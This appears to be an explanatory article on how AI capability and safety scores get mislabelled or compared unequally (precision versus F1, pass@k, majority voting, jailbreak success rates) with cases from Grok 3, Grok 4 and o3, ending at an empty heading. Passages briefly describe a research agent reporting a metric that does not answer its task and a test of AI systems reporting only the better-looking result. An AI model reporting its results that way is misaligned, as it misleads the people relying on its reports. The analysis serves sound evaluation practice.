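# Metric substitution errors in AI safety and capability claims, and how reviewers catch them

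## What metric substitution is and which measures get confused

Metric substitution is a reporting error in which someone quotes a real test result under the name of a different measure, or compares it with a result from a different measure. Published tests of AI systems often include many scores that are easy to confuse because they come from the same experiment, have similar names and run from 0 to 100%.

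Suppose a company builds a filter to block dangerous requests to its chatbot and tests it on 1,000 messages. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really were dangerous, is 47%, but the company announces it as 59%. That figure is actually the filter's F1 score, which combines precision with a second measure. A reader would conclude that about six in ten of the blocked messages were dangerous, when more than half were harmless.

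This is the simplest form of the error, a wrong label. The second form is an unequal comparison, which can occur even when every number is labeled correctly. For example, a developer lets its own model try each problem 64 times, counts the problem as solved if any try works, and charts the score beside a rival's score from a single try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Readers need a like-for-like figure, which is the result when both sides use the same measure.

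The third form is a label lost in copying. A results table labels a number "F1" or "best of 64 tries", the summary repeats the number without the label, and a headline then calls it accuracy. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks (standard test sets), argues that people who choose a benchmark seldom read the methodological appendices and rely on metric names and headline numbers, which "travel more easily than their operational definitions". Testing software also has to drop some labels when it summarises results. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reduces a whole test to one number in its list of results. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, that number is by default the first metric of the first score, but the user can choose another, and the log then records that choice.

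Metric substitution does not imply a motive, because accidentally reading from a neighbouring column and deliberately choosing the better-looking one can produce the same sentence.

### Precision, recall and their relatives

The numbers for the invented filter come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), recast here as a safety test. Of the 1,000 messages, 100 were harmful.

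| | Filter blocked it | Filter let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless message | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

A table of this kind is called a confusion table (or confusion matrix), and the five measures below all come from its cells.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of blocked messages that were harmful | 80 / 170 | 47% |
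| Recall (also sensitivity or true positive rate) | Share of harmful messages that the filter blocked | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless messages that the filter blocked | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Accuracy | Share of all messages that the filter handled correctly | (80 + 810) / 1,000 | 89% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) | 59% |

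F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays closer to the lower of the two. It always falls between them, so reporting F1 as precision overstates a filter's precision whenever recall is higher, as it is here.

The false positive rate is also easily confused with the share of blocked messages that were harmless. In this test, the first is 10% and the second is 53%. Both percentages count the same 90 messages, but the false positive rate divides them by the 900 harmless messages in the test, while the other divides them by the 170 messages that the filter blocked. Accuracy is very little help in judging a filter when harmful messages are rare, because a filter that blocked nothing would score 90% on this test, one point higher than the real filter.

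*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared ways of combining three AI graders that decide whether a mathematical proof deserves a pass. One rule passed a proof if a majority of the graders passed it, and another only if all three did. Both rules agreed with the human verdict on 87.3% of 600 proofs, but precision was 77.6% for the majority rule and 86.1% for the unanimous one. Reporting the majority rule's F1 score of 84.3% as its precision would hide most of this difference.

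Even a correct metric name can be ambiguous. Solanke lists three safety benchmarks that all report an F1 score but differ in what they count as a positive and in the unit they score (one scores individual claims). "Accuracy" and "safety score" are ambiguous in the same way. Solanke argues from examples and concedes that a systematic count of such cases would strengthen the argument.

### Scores from repeated attempts

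Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a model may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Testers therefore often run each task several times and need an aggregation rule to combine the attempts into one score. In the invented example below, a model tries each of five problems five times.

| Task | Correct tries out of 5 | Is the most common answer right? | Is any answer right? |
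|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | yes | yes |
| B | 3 | yes | yes |
| C | 2 (the three wrong answers all differ) | yes | yes |
| D | 1 (the four wrong answers agree) | no | yes |
| E | 0 | no | no |
| Score | 44% | 60% | 80% |

The single-attempt score, usually written pass@1, is the chance that one try succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Here it is 11 correct tries out of 25, or 44%. Averaging matters because a single run of a short test gives a noisy score. *Evaluation is All You Need*, a 2025 paper on how test design inflates scores, reports running one model dozens of times on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Single runs scored between 60% and 80%, with an average of about 72%. A developer who ran the test ten times and quoted the best run as "pass@1" would be substituting one measure for another. Software defaults also differ. Inspect averages over repeated tries,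 while lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used testing tool, scores only the first try by default, according to its manual, *Scoring and Metrics*.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, so pass@5 in the example is 80%. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) reports that a small model, given four tries at each 2025 AIME problem, succeeded on 33.3% of its tries and solved 46.7% of the problems at least once.

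Majority vote, often written cons@k (for "consensus"), scores only the most common answer among the k tries. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. The winning answer doesn't need an actual majority. In task C, two matching correct answers beat three wrong ones that differ from each other. Inspect's "mode" rule instead picks the most common score, where each score is either right or wrong. Under that rule task C fails, and the total over the same 25 tries drops from 60% to 40%.

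In best-of-n, the model produces n outputs and a selector picks the one to be scored. The selector may be a second model trained to rate answers; *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) gives this as the main difference from majority vote, which needs no rater. In the example, best-of-5 could score anywhere from 20%, if the selector picked a wrong answer whenever there was one, to 80%, if it always picked a right answer when there was one. The upper limit equals pass@5. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes pass@k as best-of-k with a selector that already knows the test results. The paper tested a version of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, on 164 programming problems. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when its own confidence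 was used to choose one, and 77.5% when any correct sample counted.

All three measures are legitimate. A programmer with automatic tests can generate 100 candidates and keep one that passes, so 77.5% is the relevant figure for that use. The success rate is much lower for someone who sees a single autocomplete suggestion.

Inspect offers two rules whose names are easy to confuse. Under "pass_at_k", one success in k tries is enough, while under "pass_k", all k tries must succeed. On the five tasks, the first gives 80% and the second 20%.

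*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mislabelled pass@k that is harder to spot. The measure requires independent attempts at the whole task, but the faulty software applies the formula to the individual checks within a single attempt. If a program passes four checks out of ten, a random draw of five checks contains at least one pass in 246 cases out of 252, so the formula returns a "pass@5" of 97.6% for a program that does not work. On synthetic data, the faulty version gave three simulated agents scores of about 0.97, while the correct calculation gave one agent 0.125 and the other two zero. Because the agents were simulated, the size of that gap does not indicate how large the error would be on real leaderboards, but the mechanism does not depend on the simulation.

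Safety tests use aggregation rules too. Suppose the five tasks are harmful requests, and a correct try is one in which an attacker got the model to comply. The attack success rate is then the share of harmful goals for which the attack succeeds, according to a human or automatic judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. The model in the table complies 44% of the time under a one-try rule and 80% under an any-of-five rule. The model's developer would prefer to report the 44%, while a research team publishing a new attack would prefer the 80%.

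Chouldechova and colleagues also found no standard vocabulary for these rules. One study of attacks used "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one variant of the attack worked. Another used it for the success rate of the single best variant across all goals.

### Neighbouring faults

Plenty of other things can make a reported score misleading. A rough way to recognise metric substitution is to ask whether the right label, or a like-for-like figure, would repair the claim. (In practice the repair may be out of reach. Chouldechova and colleagues note that recalculating a score afterwards is often infeasible unless the testers kept very detailed logs.)

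A fabricated number has no test behind it, so no label would be right for it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a 2026 study of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes a case near the border between fabrication and substitution. The task called for a prediction error, but the AI agent reported a gap of 24 percentage points in digital technology adoption between small firms of different sizes. The study classes this as a mismatch of metric and objective, "not fabrication", because the agent did the calculations honestly. The agent also named its measures correctly, so the case is a substitution only if the 24 points are treated as an answer to the question about prediction error.

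Contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, is a different problem from metric substitution. A contaminated result is invalid even if the score is named correctly and both sides of a comparison use the same measure. Relabelling the score doesn't fix this; the model has to be tested on new questions.

A poorly chosen benchmark may be scored and labelled correctly and still have little to do with the claim it supports. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which tests automated research systems for bad research practices, treats benchmark choice, data leakage and metric misuse as separate faults. Its test for metric misuse gives a system two equally valid accuracy measures, corrupts the test data so that one of them looks worse, and checks whether the system reports only the better one. Doing so is selective reporting, which omits a result without mislabelling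 any. It becomes metric substitution when the writer lets readers mistake the reported result for the omitted one.

Finally, a developer may report the right measure for the wrong model, by testing one version, releasing another, and publishing the first version's score under the second one's name. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the exact model version they tested.

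### Model reports and their readers

Many of the scores appear in model reports, which are developers' published accounts of how they tested a model and what they found. These reports are also called model cards or system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced the idea for a range of readers, including engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. Reports on the most capable models now also cover dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues observe that leading companies cite these results to support important claims about a model's risk, and that governments and outside experts need them to judge how much caution is warranted.

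Some of this reporting has legal force. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the largest developers' reports must include assessments of catastrophic risk, and that a system card or model card containing the required information meets the requirement. In the European Union, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a model report to a regulator, the AI Office, before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

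## The arithmetic of a flattering measure

Short formulas connect most of the measures defined above. A reader can use them to work out how far a mislabelled number could be from the correct one, and sometimes to calculate the correct one from other figures in the same report.

### F1 quoted as precision

Write P for precision and R for recall. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), and subtracting P from it leaves

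F1 − P = P(R − P) / (P + R)

Everything on the right except R − P is positive, so F1 exceeds precision exactly when recall exceeds precision.

A filter with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.95 has an F1 score of 2 × 0.60 × 0.95 / 1.55, or about 0.74, so reporting that score as precision overstates precision by 14 points. Because the formula is symmetric, a more cautious filter with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 has the same F1 score, but the same mislabel understates its precision by 21 points. The error therefore makes filters that block a lot (high recall, many false alarms) look more precise than they are, and filters that block sparingly look less precise.

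The overstatement is also limited. For any given precision P, the gap between F1 and precision is widest at a recall of 100%, where it equals P(1 − P) / (1 + P), which never exceeds about 0.17. F1 is always less than twice the precision. If an announced "precision" is 30 points too high, a mix-up with F1 can't be the whole explanation.

Some reports give F1 and recall but leave out precision. Multiplying out the definition and collecting the terms in P gives

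P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

For the first filter, this gives 0.60, or 0.61 if the reader starts from the rounded F1 of 0.74, so the last digit is uncertain. Reviewers can also use the definition to check whether reported figures are consistent. If a summary reports 74% precision and 95% recall, the F1 score should be 83%. If the results table lists 74% under F1 instead, the summary probably gives the F1 score as precision.

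All of this assumes the ordinary F1 score. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that the general F-measure allows unequal weights on precision and recall. With recall weighted four times as heavily (the "F2" score), the first filter gets 0.85. According to *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024), the weights must come from considerations outside the test, so an "F-score" reported without its weights can't be converted into another measure.

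Powers thinks the F-measure is unsuitable for most purposes. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) makes a milder complaint, that an average of precision and recall "has no interpretation as a probability". Precision of 60% means that 60 of every 100 blocked messages were harmful. An F1 score of 74% is not a percentage of any group of messages, which may be part of why readers so easily mistake it for something else.

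### The effect of rarity

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 5,090 blocked messages, 95 are harmful, so precision is about 2%. Accuracy is 95%, because the filter classifies 95% of each group correctly.

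In general, if h is the share of messages that are harmful,

precision = h × recall / (h × recall + (1 − h) × false positive rate)

The table applies this to the same filter on four different mixes of messages.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Accuracy | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 68% | 79% |
| 1% | 95% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 4% |

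Recall and the false positive rate are the same in every row of the table because each is calculated from only one group of messages, harmful or harmless. Precision combines the two groups, so it depends on both the filter and the mix of messages it receives. A developer could measure 95% precision on a test set that is half harmful, label the figure correctly, and still mislead anyone who applies it to live traffic. To reach even 50% precision when 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, this filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, roughly one-fiftieth of its current rate.

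Averaging can hide the problem completely. *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment* (2014), a study of relations between word meanings, calculates precision for each class and averages the results, weighted by class size, which it describes as standard practice. The same calculation gives 99.9% for the filter in the bottom row, because nearly all the weight goes to the harmless messages and almost everything the filter lets through is harmless. The correct name for this figure is "weighted precision". Calling it just "precision" would suggest that 99.9% of the messages the filter flags are harmful, when only 2% are.

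### Estimating pass@k

If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of recorded tries.

The usual method comes from Chen and colleagues. Run n tries, with n at least as large as k, count the successes c, and calculate

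pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible set of k tries that one could draw from the n recorded ones, and the numerator counts the sets made up entirely of failures. The result is the chance that a random set of k recorded tries contains a success, which is also how *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets it. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

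Chen and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Running k tries and checking whether any succeeds is also unbiased but very noisy, so they ran 200 tries per task for values of k up to 100.

Putting the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k is a simple shortcut, but it gives a score that is too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing tries with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in one set. For a task with a true success rate of 10%, pass@10 is 65%, but the shortcut gives an average of 57% if the tester ran 20 tries and 63% if the tester ran 100. Two developers with equally good models could therefore publish different pass@10 scores just because one ran more tries.

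### Why the single-attempt average does not fix pass@k

Pass@k depends on how a model's successes are spread across a benchmark's tasks, which differ in difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes pass@k as an average over the distribution of task success rates. Here are three invented models that all succeed on 10% of single attempts.

| Success rates across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
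|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For any benchmark, pass@k lies between pass@1 and 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, and it reaches the upper bound only if all tasks are equally hard. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving, a limit that *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) also derives.

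This range is wide in practice. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of its programming problems with one sample each and 77.5% with 100 samples each. If every sample had had a 37.7% chance of solving its problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. A reader who knew only the 77.5% figure could conclude only that the one-sample rate, pass@1, was between 1.5% and 77.5%.

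*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could guess the answers to 522 questions about images and videos with the images and videos removed. It averaged 6.6% over three attempts per question. It answered 67 questions (12.8%) correctly at least once and 4 (0.8%) all three times. If every question had been equally difficult, it would have been expected to answer 18.5% correctly at least once and practically none all three times. The same run can therefore be reported as 0.8%, 6.6% or 12.8%, and readers can't convert one score into another without the question-by-question results.

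The ranking of two models can also change with the number of attempts allowed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends publishing pass@k scores for several values of k up to 256, because extra training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its score over many attempts.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

Majority voting makes a model more likely to give whichever answer it already favours on each question. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows this for questions with two possible answers. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, a vote over three tries is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. Accuracy on a question the model gets right 60% of the time rises to 65%, while accuracy on one it gets right 40% of the time falls to 35%. As votes are added, the first approaches 100% and the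 second approaches zero.

The average over a benchmark can therefore rise or fall with more votes, even when it starts above 50%. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of answering correctly on two thirds of the questions and a 90% chance on the rest, for an average of 60%. Three votes raise the score to about 61%. Adding more votes then lowers it towards 33%, because the majority answer ends up correct only on the easy third.

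*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a rise and fall of this kind for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that was checking other AI systems' work against lists of criteria. On the fifth of criteria where it was usually wrong, its accuracy dropped from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. (The zero is automatic, because the same nine runs determined which criteria counted as "usually wrong".)

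A tester can't predict from single-attempt accuracy alone whether voting will raise or lower a model's accuracy, but two attempts per question are sometimes enough. Liu proves that a vote over three attempts is certain to beat a single attempt if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Sampling error complicates this on small tests. Liu also observed a model with lower single-attempt accuracy overtaking another once both used voting, so a chart that uses voting for only one model may get the ranking wrong as well as the size of the gap.

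*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a majority vote over many tries settles on the model's single most likely answer. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can therefore win with less than a 50% chance on each try. At 30%, it wins if the wrong answers are scattered, but loses if one of them has a 40% chance. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are often scattered. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on competition problems from 26.5% to 42.0%. A majority vote over 64 tries, the measure at issue in the dispute over xAI's Grok 3 chart, can greatly raise the score of whichever model gets it.

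On hard multiple-choice questions, the average gain from voting is smaller and hides losses on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the individual questions. The average can rise while accuracy falls on most questions because a question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose only 20 points, while one where the right answer is narrowly the most common can gain 60 or more.

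### Why best-of-n cannot exceed pass@n

If a best-of-n selector picks a correct output, at least one of the n outputs was correct, so pass@n also counts that task as solved. On the same outputs, with the same test of correctness, best-of-n can therefore equal but not exceed pass@n. The same is true of majority voting, since the winning answer must have appeared at least once.

A bad method for selecting among a model's samples can do worse than picking at random, and Chen and colleagues found that one of their own confidence measures sometimes did slightly worse. Better selectors still fall well short of the ceiling, which is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), that share eventually passed 95%, while voting and trained raters stopped improving before 100 samples.

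The rarity problem again explains part of the shortfall. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions to a task are correct, and that a checker accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts a solution, the accepted solution is correct 69% of the time. This figure is the checker's precision, and allowing more tries does not improve it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion for software tests, where wrong programs that happen to pass limit what resampling can achieve.

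### The reversal between capability and safety claims

The formula for repeated attempts is the same whether or not success is desirable. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) defines the success of repeated jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) just as it defines pass@k, with a harmful request in place of a problem. A high success rate makes the developer look good on pass@k but bad on jailbreaks.

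A model looks more capable when a task counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A 10% success rate on one attempt can become 65% over ten. A model looks safer when only one attempt is measured, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, an attacker who asks 100 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 392 tries, the number used in one published attack that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the probability is 98%.

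A test of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer network, measures a skill just as a coding benchmark does, but the developer usually cites the result to show that the risk is low. The developer could therefore benefit from reporting pass@k for coding and pass@1 for hacking in the same model report, even with every number correctly labelled.

The 63% figure applies to a request with a 1% chance of success on each try. If 1% is an average over many requests, 63% is the upper limit, as explained above. A model that always complies with one request in 100 and never with the others stays at 1% however often the attacker asks. Chouldechova and colleagues saw an intermediate case in their experiments, where the one-try average barely changed between most settings while the any-of-49 rate rose. The same single-attempt safety figure can therefore accompany very different levels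 of protection against a persistent attacker.

### Where independence fails

The formulas for repeated tries assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. Liu lists several ways this assumption can fail, including hidden reuse of stored results by the server and feedback from one call to the next. The direction of the error depends on the cause. If a model runs with its randomness switched off and returns the identical refusal each time, 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the request may do better than 63%, because later tries are more likely to succeed than the first. AI agents also change files as they work, so Jiang and colleagues note that testers have to reset the environment between runs. Otherwise, the second attempt can start from what the first one left behind.

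The most extreme failure is the software error that Jiang and colleagues describe, in which the individual checks on one program are treated as independent attempts. These checks are far from independent, because a single bug can make many of them fail together. The score also depends on how many checks there are, so two broken programs that each pass 40% of their checks can score differently. The earlier program, which passed four out of ten, gets a "pass@5" of 97.6%. A program that passes two out of five gets 100%, because a draw of five from five always includes the two passes.

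Jiang and colleagues also ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, once on each of five tasks from a real software project. Its changes passed 80% of the hidden checks on average, but it fully solved only one task.

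## Documented cases: capability results compared on unequal terms

### Grok 3 and the vote over 64 tries

In February 2025, xAI presented its model Grok 3 on a livestream. The written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), followed on February 19 and reported a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. A chart showed two Grok 3 models ahead of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting.

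Grok 3's score of 93.3% came from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem, while o3-mini-high's score came from single attempts. OpenAI employees quickly pointed out that xAI's chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same vote, according to Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3’s benchmarks?* (2025). The figures below are from Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

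| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote over 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | left out |

o3-mini-high comes first on single attempts, the only measure available for all three models. The 2025 AIME has 30 problems, so it led Grok 3 mini by only one or two problems and Grok 3 by about three. Its 86.6% comes from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests, whereas the two Grok figures are xAI's own.

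Nobody can calculate the missing score from the others, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the table shows that it could have changed the ranking. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3 and about 9 to Grok 3 mini, which reversed the order of xAI's two models. A gain of 7 points would have put o3-mini-high ahead of both.

Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, made the harshest accusation. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) quotes his post of February 20, in which he regretted "the incentives for the grok team to cheat and deceive in evals". He offered no evidence of intent in the post, and xAI had named the voting method in the same sentence as the score, which makes deliberate concealment seem unlikely. Power also wrote that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every evaluation. The AIME 2025 figures don't establish that, and DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3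 Scales Up* reports that both Grok 3 reasoning models beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, science questions and coding. However, the article also says the Grok models used a large, unspecified amount of computation, so that comparison may also have been unequal.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied to Power: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had published charts that mixed single attempts with votes over 64 tries. But as Data Phoenix explains, xAI gave the extra tries to the model it was promoting, while OpenAI gave them to the older o1. OpenAI's chart showed that o3-mini-high, the model it was promoting, beat o1 with a single attempt even when o1 had the benefit of voting. Because the comparison favored o1, OpenAI's claim would probably have held on equal terms as well.

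Tech Edition gives a second answer, that OpenAI had mainly compared its own models with each other. This answer is weaker because an unequal chart can mislead a customer choosing between two OpenAI models just as easily as one choosing between OpenAI and xAI.

Another defence was that single attempts aren't equal either, since one attempt by a reasoning model can involve a little computation or a great deal. One participant in the dispute, quoted by LatestLY, thought that OpenAI's single-attempt score for o3-mini-high deserved more scrutiny than xAI's chart. An independent researcher compiled a chart with voting scores for nearly every model, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the cost of reaching each score was still unknown. Differences in computation are a good reason to publish costs next to scores, but they are a weak defence of the 93.3%, since xAI hadn't published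 the cost of that figure either.

### Grok 4's tools, graders and subset

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it paid Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, to assess the model's mathematical ability. Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* called some of xAI's launch charts misleading, but said this did not undermine its overall conclusion that the model had reached the frontier in mathematics.

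One complaint was that xAI's charts included scores for Grok 4 with access to Python on two contests that people are meant to take by hand. Epoch illustrates the problem with a 2025 AIME question about how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count them, but without one, Grok 4 found the answer in 2 of 100 tries.

xAI also published Grok 4's scores without tools, so a like-for-like comparison was possible. Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* gives the 2025 AIME scores without tools as 91.7% for Grok 4, 88.9% for OpenAI's o3 and 88.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Python, Grok 4 scored 98.4%. Comparing that with o3's 88.9% suggests a lead of nearly 10 points, but the lead on equal terms was about 3 points, or less than one problem. Epoch's own comparison, which combines results from three contests on which outsiders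 tested the models, also gives Grok 4 a 3-point lead over the previous best models, 88% to 85%.

Epoch also complained about the grading. xAI reported 61.9% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers. The contest has six problems, each requiring a written proof worth up to seven points, and xAI's staff graded Heavy's proofs. The company told Epoch that Heavy reliably solved three of the problems and sometimes earned five or six points on the two hardest. Three full solutions are worth 50%, so the other 12 percentage points must have come from partial credit.

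Epoch's reviewer read xAI's top-rated solutions to the two hardest problems and found errors in both. One used a step that is valid only for a finite number of points, although the problem has infinitely many. The other was supposed to prove that whole cupcakes can be shared out fairly, but proved it only for fractions of cupcakes. The reviewer was inclined to mark this second solution more harshly than xAI had. A fair comparison would need the same graders to mark every model's proofs without knowing which model wrote them, and no such figure exists. Epoch noted that no company met this standard at the time.

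MathArena's test of Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how testers can handle unequal conditions openly. Each model produced 32 answers per problem and picked the best in a knockout tournament that it judged itself. Many of Grok 4's answers were only a line or so long. xAI then suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, and MathArena reran the test with that prompt. Grok 4 scored 12% in the first run and 21% in the second. The second score was no longer on equal terms with the other models' results, so MathArena published both and explained why. Epoch concluded that Grok 4 had done badly in both runs.

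xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) calls Grok 4 Heavy "the first model to score 50%" on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The next section of the announcement gives the score as 50.7%, with the note "text-only subset". The full exam has 2,500 questions and includes both text and images, according to Scientific American. Weights & Biases puts Heavy's score with tools at 44.4%, so Heavy had not reached 50% on the whole exam. The announcement omitted the qualifier from the sentence readers were most likely to repeat, although it included it a few lines later.

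### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The dispute over o3 is harder to resolve, because the measure, the model and the test may all have changed between the two reported scores. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, which it had not yet released, had solved 25.2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The next-best model had solved 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

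Several news reports presented the gap as a broken promise, but Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had qualified the December score in a livestream quoted in *Nobody's Perfect*, saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". This meant that the model could spend an unusually large amount of computation on its answers. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI had announced two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch didn't know what the higher scores measured. Glazer suggested that they might reflect extreme computation, tools, supporting software, majority voting or some combination of these.

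Epoch's result of about 10% for the public o3 is therefore close to OpenAI's own lower figure. If the press had quoted that figure in December, o3's reported score on this test would have been about five times the next-best model's, rather than twelve times, and April's result would not have been surprising.

The smaller model, o3-mini, allows a somewhat cleaner comparison because it was already public. At high effort, it scored 11% in Epoch's test, while OpenAI's higher figure was 25% or more. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* links the high score to a Python tool and suggests that OpenAI may also have been better at bringing out the model's abilities. Glazer was "pretty sure" that no member of the public could get that performance from it.

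The o3 model itself had also changed. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that, according to Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday usefulness. Some of the 15-point drop may be due to that change and some to the revised problem set. The share due to each can't be determined without a run of the December model on the April problems, or of the April model with December's computation.

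So Epoch's test shows roughly what users of the released model could expect, but doesn't show that the December figure was false. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported it accurately but said, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on held-out problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch needed the company's permission to disclose the funding. That is a serious conflict of interest for a test of OpenAI's models, but it has no bearing on what the 25% measured.

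Anyone who relied on the 25% figure would also have ranked OpenAI's models incorrectly. In Epoch's April results, o4-mini (15% to 19%) and o3-mini both scored higher than the full o3.

The name "FrontierMath" has since come to cover even more variation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest 43 now form a separate set called Tier 4. Epoch now lets a model process up to a million tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with 100,000 in its report on Grok 4. Two Epoch scores correctly labelled "FrontierMath" can therefore come from different questions and from token limits that differ by a factor of ten. A chart running from o3's 25% in 2024 to a Tier 4 score in 2026 would compare results from different tests.

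### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

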